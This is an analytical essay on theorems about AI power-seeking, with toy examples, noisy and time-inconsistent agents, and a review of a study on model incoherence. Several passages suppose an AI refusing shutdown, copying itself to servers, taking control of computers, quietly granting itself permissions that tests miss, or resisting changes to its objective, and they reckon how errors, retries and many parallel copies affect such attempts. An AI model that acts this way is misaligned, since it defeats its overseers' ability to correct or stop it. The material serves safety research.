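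The theorem counts arrangements rather than averaging probabilities, so applying it takes a further step. If an arrangement favors death, death has a probability above one-half. Swapping the values of death and the cherry gives that probability to the cherry, so the new arrangement favors survival. Swapping the values of death and the apple does the same for the apple. The two swaps can never lead to the same arrangement, because the cherry and the apple cannot both have a probability above one-half. The rule therefore meets the conditions for twofold retargetability. With one ending on the left and m on the right, the same argument shows that it is m-fold retargetable.

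This argument only requires the player to treat endings according to their values, regardless of what the endings are. He does not have to prefer higher values to lower ones, or have a ranking at all.

Actions often lead to gambles instead of certain endings, so Turner and Tadepalli define EU-determined rules, whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. Suppose we swap death and the cherry in every gamble and in the utility function. Each gamble's expected utility stays the same, because the swap only reorders the terms of the sum. An EU-determined rule therefore chooses each gamble with the same probability as before, so every such rule is symmetric.

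They prove that every such rule has the tendency if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one and the exchanges that create the copies leave the full menu of options unchanged. This covers some strange agents, such as one that always picks the plan with an expected utility closest to 7. It also covers mixtures of rules. Suppose Pac-Man tosses a coin at the fork and brings about his best ending on heads and his worst on tails. He survives half of the time when death is worth 10 or 0, and always when death is worth 5, so no assignment of these values makes him more likely to die than to survive.

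The requirement about copies remains important, because having more options on one side does not ensure that even a maximizer chooses that side in most arrangements. Suppose the fruits on the right come from a machine with two buttons. One gives a cherry with probability 0.6 and an apple with probability 0.4, and the other reverses these probabilities. The player still has two options on the right and one on the left, but neither button gives a certain outcome, so the right contains no copy of certain death. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 7 and 0 in some order. When death is worth 7, the better button has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so a maximizer prefers to die. He also prefers to die when death is worth 10, so he goes left in four of the six arrangements.

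### Which of the rules are coherent

The optimal player and the player who picks at random among endings tied for best both have coherent preferences and follow them. The minimizer does too, but its utility function is the negative of the one it was given. The Boltzmann and best-of-two players each have a coherent ranking, but their choices are noisy and do not always follow it.

The satisficer's behavior is harder to fit to any utility function. With a threshold of 3, it treats outcomes worth 10 and 4 alike, because both meet the threshold. If each outcome is mixed with equal probability with an outcome worth 0, the resulting gambles have expected utilities of 5 and 2. Only the first meets the threshold, so the satisficer always chooses it.

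If we interpret his equal treatment of the original outcomes as indifference, he violates the independence axiom. An agent that satisfies all four axioms and is indifferent between two outcomes must remain indifferent when each is mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportion. Alternatively, we could say that he prefers 10 to 4 but doesn't act on that preference. In that case his preferences may be coherent, but he is still not an expected-utility maximizer.

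The satisficer's choices among guaranteed endings would not reveal any of this, because he makes the same choices as a maximizer who assigns 1 to every ending that is good enough and 0 to the rest. The two differ on gambles. The satisficer accepts a half-and-half gamble between outcomes worth 10 and 0 as good enough and treats it like a guaranteed 10, but the maximizer would value it at only one-half.

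The quantilizer's choices are inconsistent even without gambles. Suppose four options are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and it picks at random from the top half. It takes the option worth 3 half of the time. If the two worst options are removed, the top half contains only the option worth 4, so the quantilizer never takes the option worth 3. Removing options it would never have chosen has changed its choice, and no fixed ranking explains this. If it ranked 4 above 3, it should never have taken 3 from the larger menu. If it was indifferent between them, it would have no reason to refuse 3 from the smaller one.

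Someone could get the quantilizer to accept a mediocre option by adding enough worse ones to the menu. Yet at the fork, the quantilizer's choices favor survival in four arrangements and death in two, just like the optimal player's. The violation doesn't change the count because the rule treats every ending the same way.

These examples show that a rule can have the tendency without satisfying the axioms. But they depart from the standard model only at the final step, where the agent turns expected utilities into a choice. Each of the seven players has a single utility function that gives every ending a number, and evaluates gambles by their expected utility. The examples therefore don't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which have no single utility function to permute, or agents whose objectives change along the way, which have more than one.

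### Three levels of assumption

The theorems about power-seeking therefore differ in how much they assume about the agent.

| Theorem | What the agent has | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies (2021) | One reward function | Always follows a best plan |
| EU-determined rules (2022) | One utility function | In any way that depends only on expected utilities |
| Retargetable rules (2022) | Any setting that permutations can rearrange | In any way that enough rearrangements can redirect |

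The theorem about retargetable rules doesn't require utilities. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a rule whose setting is a whole number from 1 to 6. Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. The permutations rearrange the six numbers, so swapping 1 with any of the other five changes the outcome from death to survival. The rule is therefore fivefold retargetable, and Pac-Man survives under five of the six settings. An agent like this needs no preferences, so it makes little sense to ask whether its preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

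For an EU-determined rule, the tendency follows from the agent's options, so nobody needs to calculate what the rule does under each utility function. With the numbered rule, the options don't determine the tendency. Someone could just as easily write a rule under which Pac-Man dies if the number is anything from 1 to 5 and survives only if it is 6. The options would still be two fruits and one death, but five of the six settings would lead to death. Applying the most general theorem therefore requires finding out how the rule responds to changes in its setting, and once that is known, the counting adds little.

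The general theorem also does not produce a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a rule has three settings and can lead to three outcomes, X, Y and Z, with these probabilities:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Two of the three settings make X more likely than Y, two make Y more likely than Z, and two make Z more likely than X. The relation "more likely under most settings" can therefore be circular, like majority preferences in an election with three candidates. Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited form of transitivity for it. A result comparing two sets of outcomes may therefore be of little use in predicting where the agent will end up when other outcomes are possible.

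### Rules that resist redirection

Under the simplest rule without the tendency, which Turner and Tadepalli call stubborn, a player goes left and dies whatever the setting is. No permutation can redirect him, so the theorem does not apply, and every member of every orbit leads to death.

A player who always went right for the cherry would be equally stubborn, but his rule counts as retargetable from death to fruit. The definition only places conditions on settings under which the rule favors death, so a rule with no such settings meets them automatically. Turner and Tadepalli note that a player who picks an ending at random, ignoring his utility function, is retargetable in this trivial way. The term is therefore somewhat misleading, because a rule can be technically retargetable even if no change to its objective would affect the agent's behavior.

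A decision rule can also be partly stubborn. The result about quantilizers assumes that the agent starts from a uniform distribution over its options, but a designer may want it to start from a distribution of ordinary, trusted behavior. Suppose this distribution gives death a probability of 0.8 and each fruit 0.1, and the player draws from the best half of the options, as measured by these probabilities. Even when death is worth 0, the two fruits make up only 0.2 of the 0.5 he draws from, so he dies with probability 0.6. He is even more likely to die when death is worth more, so all six arrangements favor death.

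This quantilizer still responds to his utility function, but not enough to offset a base distribution that assigns different probabilities to death and fruit. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result holds for any base distribution in which every option in the larger set is at least as likely as every option in the smaller one. This example's distribution does not meet that condition.

A designer could instead keep the rule symmetric and change the environment. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favor entering it, by the same theorem that was meant to show that agents avoid shutdown. The three game-over screens on the left of Pac-Man's fork had the same effect on an optimal player. With those screens, any symmetric rule,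 not just optimal play, leads to a fruit only two-fifths of the time on average.

Thorstad expects defenders of the theorem to reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. He has considerable sympathy for this reply but argues that it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

A designer could also add a fixed reward for shutting down. This example is not in Turner and Tadepalli's paper, but it uses the same three endings, with death standing for shutdown. Suppose the designer adds 6 to the value of shutdown, whatever values the agent's task assigns to the endings. The agent then picks the ending with the highest total.

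| Task value of shutdown | Total with the bonus | Best alternative | Choice | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 5 | Shut down | 2 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | Shut down | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | Carry on | 2 |

Four of the six arrangements now favor shutdown, and the rule is no longer retargetable from shutdown to survival. If an agent has task values of 10 for shutdown, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, exchanging the values of shutdown and the cherry leaves shutdown with a total of 11 against the cherry's 10, so the agent still shuts down. The rule is instead twofold retargetable in the opposite direction, because exchanging shutdown's task value with either fruit's turns every agent that carries on into one that shuts down, and the two exchanges never lead to the same arrangement. The theorem still applies, but it now implies a tendency to shut down.

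The agent is still coherent, because in each arrangement it maximizes a single utility function, the task value plus the bonus, and its preferences satisfy all four axioms. A coherent agent can therefore fail to be retargetable. Conversely, the quantilizer with a uniform base distribution has a retargetable rule, but no fixed ranking explains its choices.

The bonus's effect depends on its size relative to the other values. If it were 4, shutdown with a task value of 5 would total only 9, and the usual four arrangements would favor carrying on. The same would happen if the bonus stayed at 6 and the task values were 100, 50 and 0. A designer who wanted the bonus to work for every task would have to limit how much a task could be worth.

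The count also depends on which values we permute. With task values of 10, 5 and 0, the agent's totals are 16 for shutdown, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. Four of the six resulting agents shut down if we permute the task values and leave the bonus attached to shutdown, but only two do if we permute the totals, which moves the bonus too. The original agent, which shuts down, is in both sets of six.

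## Noisy choice at the level of outcomes and of single steps

Noise might seem to weaken the tendency to survive, because a player who chooses more randomly is guided less by what he wants. The Boltzmann player, whose rule is retargetable, is a good test because the temperature sets how noisy his choice is. He divides each value by the temperature before taking the exponential. At a temperature near zero he almost always picks his favorite, and at a very high temperature he picks almost at random.

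### Raising the temperature

The table gives his probability of survival when death, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Turner and Tadepalli give these figures only for a temperature of 1, and the rest of the calculation is not in their paper.

| Temperature | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average | Arrangements favoring survival | Chance of getting his favorite |
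|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2/3 | 4 of 6 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.335 | 0.755 | 0.910 | 2/3 | 4 of 6 | 0.665 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.693 | 0.814 | 2/3 | 4 of 6 | 0.506 |
| 20 | 0.581 | 0.674 | 0.746 | 2/3 | 6 of 6 | 0.419 |
| 100 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.683 | 2/3 | 6 of 6 | 0.350 |

Somewhere between 10 and 20, the count jumps from four arrangements to all six. To find the exact point, let T be the temperature and let x stand for e raised to 5/T. The endings worth 10, 5 and 0 then have weights of x², x and 1, and each ending's probability is its weight divided by x² + x + 1. If death is worth 5 or 0, one of the fruits has a larger weight, so survival is more likely. If death is worth 10, death is more likely only when

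x² > x + 1

The two sides are equal when x is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The temperature is then 5/ln(1.618), or about 10.4. Above that temperature, survival is more likely than death in all six arrangements. Only the ratio between the temperature and the values matters, so with endings worth 100, 50 and 0, the jump would come at about 104.

Because the Boltzmann rule is symmetric at every temperature, the average probability of survival stays at two-thirds, the same as for a player who ignores his values and picks an ending uniformly at random.

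The theorem counts the arrangements that favor survival, regardless of how strongly they favor it. An arrangement in which the player survives 58 percent of the time counts the same as one in which he always does. The count rises as he becomes worse at getting what he wants, so a higher count doesn't mean a stronger tendency to survive. At a temperature of 20, he gets his favorite ending only 42 percent of the time, yet all six arrangements favor survival.

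The count also leaves out why the player survives. At a temperature of 1, he survives because he wants a fruit, and raising the value of death from 0 to 10 cuts his chance of survival from nearly 100 percent to under 1 percent. At a temperature of 20, he survives mostly because two of the three endings are fruits, and the same change only cuts his chance from 75 percent to 58 percent.

### Turning the wheel at random

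The Boltzmann player makes one noisy choice of an ending and then brings that ending about without a mistake. Few real agents are noisy in this way. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that this differs from noise in each step, just as picking a destination at random differs from turning the steering wheel at random.

Suppose that after going right at the fork, Pac-Man must pass ten more junctions, each with a ghost on one side. A player who picks one of the three endings at random and then steers toward it survives two times in three. A player who presses left or right at random at all eleven junctions survives one time in 2,048. Neither player considers his values, so in every arrangement the first is more likely to survive and the second is more likely to die.

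Random steering, by contrast, is not symmetric. It leads to death with probability 2,047 in 2,048, whatever value death has, because mistakes along the way lead to that one ending. Swapping death's value with the cherry's doesn't change this probability, so the theorem gives no reason to expect survival.

Turner and Tadepalli give a related example from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. They imagine that he will die unless he starts by climbing down a ladder. If his decision rule assigns a value to each action and picks the highest, climbing down is best in only one-fifth of the arrangements of values, so he usually dies. If the rule assigns values to what happens later, most arrangements favor climbing down, because he can't reach the other rooms without it. A rule that is easy to redirect between actions can therefore have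 the opposite tendency from one that is easy to redirect between consequences.

### An algorithm that cannot leave the first room

Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to study an agent that has to learn how to reach an outcome. They assume the reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, since he may be in another room, carry different items or have a different score. An agent that produces the screen with the highest reward therefore leaves under most arrangements of the rewards. So does an agent that picks a possible final screen at random and finds a way to produce it.

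A learning algorithm has to discover how to leave the first room. In Turner and Tadepalli's next case, the reward is a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet that the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, which the player needs to open the door. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many Atari games, scored zero in this one. They infer that it never picked up the key and so never came across a reward from any other room. Changing what a sword or a torch was worth therefore could not affect its training. DQN stays in the first room under every arrangement of the rewards, so rearranging them cannot retarget it to leave.

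"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" contrasts DQN with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. The paper argues that if the algorithm trains an agent that stays in the first room with the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword will make the agent leave to get the sword. The example doesn't quite work as described. The paper's list of possible inventories includes one with both items, which is always better than the key alone if both have positive value. An agent that found the best inventory would therefore leave the first room whatever those positive values were, and swapping them wouldn't change that. The algorithm would still tend to leave, but it would be retargetable only in the trivial way that a player who always goes right is.

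The broader point still holds despite this problem. DQN and a better explorer face the same temple and the same rewards, but only the better explorer tends to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally easier to retarget, because part of being impressive is that people can use the algorithm to reach many different outcomes. They also apply this to shutdown. In their view, training an agent in 2022 was not dangerous, because agents of the time could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. They did not think the incentive to stay on was absent. On this account, a power-seeking result could be false of an agent and later become true of it solely because the agent became more skilled.

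### How errors add up

The effect of noise at each step depends on the plan's length. Suppose a plan has k necessary steps, and the agent gets each one wrong independently with probability ε and can't recover from a mistake. The plan then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ.

| Error per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
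| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent carry out plans about ten times as long. It has an even chance of finishing a 69-step plan when it errs on 1 percent of steps, and a 693-step plan when it errs on 0.1 percent.

These errors can reverse the count of arrangements. Suppose Pac-Man always heads for his favorite ending but has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. If the fruits are 68 steps away, he is slightly more likely to survive than to die in the four arrangements where he wants a fruit. If they are 69 steps away, he is more likely to die in all six arrangements, even though he still wants a fruit in four of them and still goes right to get it. The theorem about retargetable rules concerns what an agent brings about, which here differs from what the agent is trying to do.

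Pac-Man would make the same choice at the fork even if he knew his error rate. If he goes right and fails, he dies, as he would have on the left. He loses nothing by trying, so he goes right in the same four arrangements however long the path is.

Most attempts to gain power are different, because a failed attempt can leave the agent worse off than if it had not tried. Suppose an AI system can carry on with its task, which is worth 0.5 to it, or first try to take control of more computers. Success is worth 1, and getting caught is worth 0. An expected-utility maximizer that knows its chances will try only if they are better than even. With a 1 percent error rate at each step, it will not start an attempt that takes more than 68 steps. Noise can therefore make a long attempt not worth starting, as well as unlikely to succeed, although an agent that overestimated its own reliability might still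 begin.

The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its attempts, perhaps because it has understood the problem, and errs on 2 percent of the steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it finishes a 100-step plan 57 percent of the time instead of 37 percent, and a 500-step plan 50 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent. We can therefore infer little about long plans from an average error rate unless we also know whether the errors cluster.

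Correcting errors can help even more. If an agent that errs on 1 percent of its steps notices nine in ten of its mistakes and can undo them, about 0.1 percent of its steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of finishing a 500-step plan rises from 0.7 percent to about 60 percent. Retrying also helps, since an agent with a 37 percent chance of finishing a plan has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If 500 copies of an agent tried at the same time, each with a 0.7 percent chance, at least one would probably succeed.

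All of this depends on mistakes being reversible. A program that fails its tests can be fixed, but an agent that sets off an alarm by copying itself to a server may not get another attempt. Its operators might also tighten security against every other copy. Attempts to gain resources against people's wishes probably involve more steps where a mistake can't be undone than ordinary work does.

Declining to shut down can take only one step. An assistant that errs on 10 percent of steps would still manage a single refusal nine times in ten, while its chance of completing a 100-step campaign would be about 3 in 100,000. But one refusal may not be enough to keep the assistant running. Suppose the operator asks again every day, and the assistant shuts down for good the first time it agrees. Even if it errs only 1 percent of the time, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 days. If the operator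 can cut the power, the assistant would have to prevent that too, which may take a long plan.

### How language models fail

Researchers have also measured how inconsistent language models' errors are. The idea comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who observed that the usual fear of misaligned AI assumes a superintelligent system would also be extremely coherent. He pointed out that humans are intelligent but still a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behavior. An AI system might likewise cause harm without pursuing any consistent goal.

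Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

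This is easiest to see in the study's coding tasks, where a program scores 1 on a unit test if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose a model's programs pass a given test in a share p of attempts. Under the study's definitions, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals p, the pass rate. A model that fails the test once in a hundred attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.99, and a model that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0.

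The measure detects noisy choice but can miss the other kinds of inconsistent goal pursuit. Suppose accepting shutdown is the correct answer, and the two assistants each accept it 70 percent of the time. Assistant A, which accepts at random, has an error-incoherence of 0.7. Assistant B always accepts one wording and always refuses another. If we treat the two wordings as separate questions, B makes the same mistake every time it errs, so its error-incoherence is 0 even though it has no single objective.

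The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), bug fixes in real software from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Other measures gave similar results.

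#### Longer reasoning

The clearest result is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions, across all the models and kinds of task. This could be partly because models think longer about harder questions, so for each question Hägele and colleagues compared the attempts that were longer than the median with the shorter ones. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

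Error-incoherence does not automatically rise when a model makes more mistakes. On a single unit test, a model whose pass rate falls from 90 percent to 50 percent makes five times as many mistakes, but its error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The measure rises only if a larger share of the model's failures are ones it would avoid on another attempt. The result is therefore not trivial for the reason given by one reader of a critical post on the forum LessWrong, who argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason to expect a consistent wrong goal to become more common too.

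The comparison within questions has a different weakness. On some questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument could support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, and the result would be weak evidence about whether the model loses track of its goal.

Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes the increase, but they suggest that small variations build up over a long sequence unless something corrects them. They also argue that language models are dynamical systems, which move from state to state by a fixed rule, and that almost no such systems optimize a fixed goal. RobertM, who criticized the paper in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, replied with Claude's answer that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models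 do because people train them to. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said it was the point, since developers have to work for every useful property, including being an optimizer. His reply leaves open how hard it is to produce an optimizer, and developers are working hard to build systems that complete long tasks.

#### Larger models

The effect of a model's size was mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed about as consistent or became less so, and that trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's errors on the hardest MMLU questions did not become less consistent.

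Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. However, the variance came from starting the models at 4,096 different points, not from random noise, because they always chose their most probable next token. RobertM objected that the small models' bias reflected a lack of ability rather than an inclination toward some other goal, so the result is little evidence about a capable system with the wrong goal.

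The third piece of evidence on size was a survey of 15 people that Sohl-Dickstein ran for his 2023 post. Some of them listed a total of 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations. Five others ranked these by intelligence and another six ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the survey's description of coherence mixed having a simple goal with not undermining oneself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but this doesn't show that Google works against itself.

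RobertM criticized the paper's abstract for selectively emphasizing the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. On four of the five groups of questions he looked at, larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the paper's three main comparisons showed a clear increase in incoherence, although he agreed that the overall relationship was complex. The researchers' summary of the study, which they revised after the criticism, calls the relationship "inconsistent". One of them conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment.

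#### Averaging answers

Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If variance made up 60 percent of a model's error, averaging 32 answers would reduce variance's share to about 4 percent. A larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between short and long attempts.

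Averaging works well for quiz answers, but as Hägele and colleagues note, it is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually cannot return to the starting point and try again. It could still average several proposed actions before taking one if it could compare them in advance.

#### What the results mean for power-seeking

Error-incoherence measures how much of a model's error is inconsistent, not how many errors it makes. RobertM asked whether he should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error would be inconsistent, but it would make very few errors. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because if copies of such a model pursued goals they were not trained to pursue, their goals would differ. This is a reasonable answer if the danger is a long campaign or a group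 of copies working together, but it is less reassuring about harm that a single act can do.

The researchers carried out the study in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of those they tested. Another commenter on the post found it absurd to suggest that agents were becoming less coherent while developers competed to raise their scores on a benchmark run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

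A longer time horizon is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' findings, because a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them is inconsistent. But the time horizon is a better guide to whether a system could finish a long plan, because it measures success directly. Even a long horizon does not imply much reliability. If a model with a 16-hour horizon failed at a constant rate, it would complete 32-hour tasks a quarter of the time and reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR's tasks also give little indication of how a model would do if people were trying to stop it.

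Neither measurement shows how often models seek power. The coding tasks in Hägele and colleagues' study record only whether the finished program passes its tests, so an agent that gave itself extra permissions along the way and then passed every test would have no error. The safety questions are more relevant, but they rely on models' self-reports, such as whether they have a survival instinct, and a model's answer may differ from what it would do.

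One of these questions illustrates why inconsistency offers limited protection. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set. A model that answered this way would be unlikely to carry out a long plan to avoid disconnection. But if one answer meant accepting disconnection, the other meant refusing, and a single reply decided the outcome, the model would still often refuse.

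## Objectives that change with context or over time

An agent whose objective changes may still reliably pursue whichever objective it has at each moment, unlike a noisy agent. If the objective changes only between episodes, the theorems can apply to each episode because the agent has one objective throughout. If it changes during an episode, there is no single objective setting to permute.

### A different objective in each episode

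Suppose Pac-Man plays the game with three endings once a day. He chooses the ending he values most on odd days and the one he values least on even days. No single utility function over the three endings explains his choices on both odd and even days, but on each day he survives under four of the six possible rankings of the endings.

The objectives for the two days can also be unrelated. Suppose he ranks the endings one way on odd days and another way on even days, and always picks the day's favorite. There are six ways to relabel the endings, and applying each one to both rankings at once takes each ranking through all six of its possible orders. He therefore survives on odd days under four of the six relabellings and on even days under four, though not necessarily the same four.

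Over two days, the player who alternates between seeking the best and worst endings survives both days only when death is worth 5, which is true in two of the six arrangements. A player who always seeks the best ending survives both days in four of the six. If Pac-Man instead draws a new arrangement at random every morning and picks the best ending, he survives any given day with probability 2/3, but he has only a 1.7 percent chance of surviving ten days in a row. If he had drawn one arrangement at the start and kept it, he would have survived all ten days with probability 2/3. So if death is permanent, a player whose objectives vary has the usual tendency to survive each episode but is much less likely to survive many in a row.

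The theorems apply episode by episode only if the context does not favor particular outcomes. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a walk on which his dog picks up something he would eat if left alone, but drops it when asked. Requests always change the dog's behavior in the same direction. Similarly, a player might add a fixed bonus to death on days when someone asks him to stop. As with the bonus for shutting down, most arrangements could then favor death on those days, and his overall record would depend on how often people asked.

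The goal also has to stay the same for the whole episode. A chatbot meets this condition if it takes its objective from each conversation and finishes the work before the conversation ends, but a system that works on one project for a month fails it if its priorities change from day to day.

### One fork and three travellers

Suppose a traveller can book a guided tour today (x), or buy a rail pass and decide next week between the coast (y) and the mountains (z). She now values x at 6, y at 10 and z at 0. Next week, she is equally likely to value them the same way or to value x at 6, y at 0 and z at 10. If she has the pass, she will go wherever she then prefers. Her choice today depends on how she takes this possible change in her preferences into account.

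| Traveller | How she judges the pass | Value of the pass | Value of the tour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Expects to want the coast | 10 | 6 | Keeps her options |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the change, judges by her present values | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 6 | Locks in the tour |
| Endorsing | Foresees the change, judges by the values she will have | ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 | 6 | Keeps her options |

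The naive traveller buys the pass to go to the coast, but half the time she ends up in the mountains. By her current values, the pass is worth 5 on average, less than the tour. The sophisticated traveller foresees this and books the tour. The endorsing traveller foresees it too but doesn't mind, because she values a trip to the mountains at 10, as she will when she takes it.

All three agents have the same objective today and the same chance of it changing. We therefore cannot tell whether an agent will keep its options open just from knowing that its objective is unstable.

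The proof about optimal policies fails for the sophisticated traveller because it assumes that she will carry out the best plan on whichever side of the fork she takes. With the pass, the best plan by her present values is to go to the coast, but her later self will make the choice. The pass therefore gives her a single gamble with equal chances of the coast and the mountains, which is not a copy of a guaranteed trip.

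This can reverse the usual count. Suppose we assign the values 10, 6 and 0 to the three trips in all six possible arrangements, and in each there is an even chance that the coast and the mountains will swap values by next week. The naive and endorsing travellers buy the pass whenever the tour is not their favorite, which is in four of the six arrangements. The sophisticated traveller buys it only in the two where the tour is worth 0.

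The reversal depends on the middle value and the chance of a swap. If the middle value were 4, the sophisticated traveller would also buy the pass in four arrangements. She would do the same with the original values if the chance of a swap were below 40 percent. A small chance that a sophisticated agent will change its mind therefore makes little difference to its choices unless its options are close in value.

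Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem allows any setting that permutations can rearrange, so one could treat the present and future values together as the setting. But one would then have to show that rearranging these values redirects the choice often enough, which it does not do for the sophisticated traveller with values of 10, 6 and 0.

### Binding a later self

Economists have long studied agents who overturn their own plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who picks the best plan for consuming a fixed stock over time. He concluded that the person would generally not stick to the plan when reconsidering it later, even if everything turned out as expected.

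This can happen even if the person's tastes stay the same, because they give less weight to more distant satisfactions. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to today, 0.5 to tomorrow and 0.4 to the day after, and can have a satisfaction of 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today, they prefer to wait for the 10, because 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.5 × 6 = 3. Tomorrow, the 6 will be immediate and the 10 will be a day away, so their weighted values will be 6 and 5, and the person will take the 6.

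Strotz proved that plans avoid this kind of reversal only if the weights shrink by a constant factor per unit of time, which he called the harmony case. Turner and colleagues discount rewards by γᵗ, which is the harmony case, so their agent would reach the same decision whenever it reconsidered its plan. With other weights, an agent could change its plan during an episode even if its reward function stayed the same.

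Strotz calls someone who doesn't recognize the inconsistency a "spendthrift". Such an agent can look power-seeking in its plans but not in its actions. Shefrin (2025), a review of economic models of changing utility functions, mentions people who put something off until tomorrow and then put it off again when tomorrow comes. An agent with this habit could include gathering resources in every plan and never gather any.

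Strotz describes two ways a person who does recognize the inconsistency can respond. They can choose a plan that takes their future disobedience into account, as the sophisticated traveller does by booking the tour. Or they can precommit, by removing some of their later self's options or attaching a penalty to those options. Strotz's epigraph is the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

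Suppose the sophisticated traveller could also buy a nonrefundable ticket to the coast. The ticket would secure the trip she values at 10, so she would pay up to 4 for it rather than take the tour. It removes an option, but it also gives her present self more control over what happens. An AI system that judged by its present values and expected its developers to change its objective would be in the same position. It might give up options that its later self would control, but also make some effort to prevent the change.

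### Wanting a larger menu

The endorsing traveller resembles the agent in a later line of work on flexibility. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who chooses among menus, from which they will later pick one item. This person finds a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Someone who knew what they would later want would have no reason for the second preference, because they would value a menu by its best item, and the best item in the combined menu is already in one of the two.

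The economist Philipp Sadowski writes Kreps's value for a menu A as a sum over the tastes s that the person might come to have:

V(A) = Σ π(s) × max u_s(x)

Here π(s) is the weight on taste s, u_s(x) is what item x is worth to someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the items on the menu. For the traveller, the tour alone is worth 6 and the pass is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10.

POWER has a similar structure, with reward functions in place of tastes, and in the simplest cases the numbers are the same. If each ending's future value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, Kreps's formula gives 1/2 for a menu with one ending and 2/3 for a menu with two. These are also the POWER of death and of the corridor that leads to two fruits, respectively.

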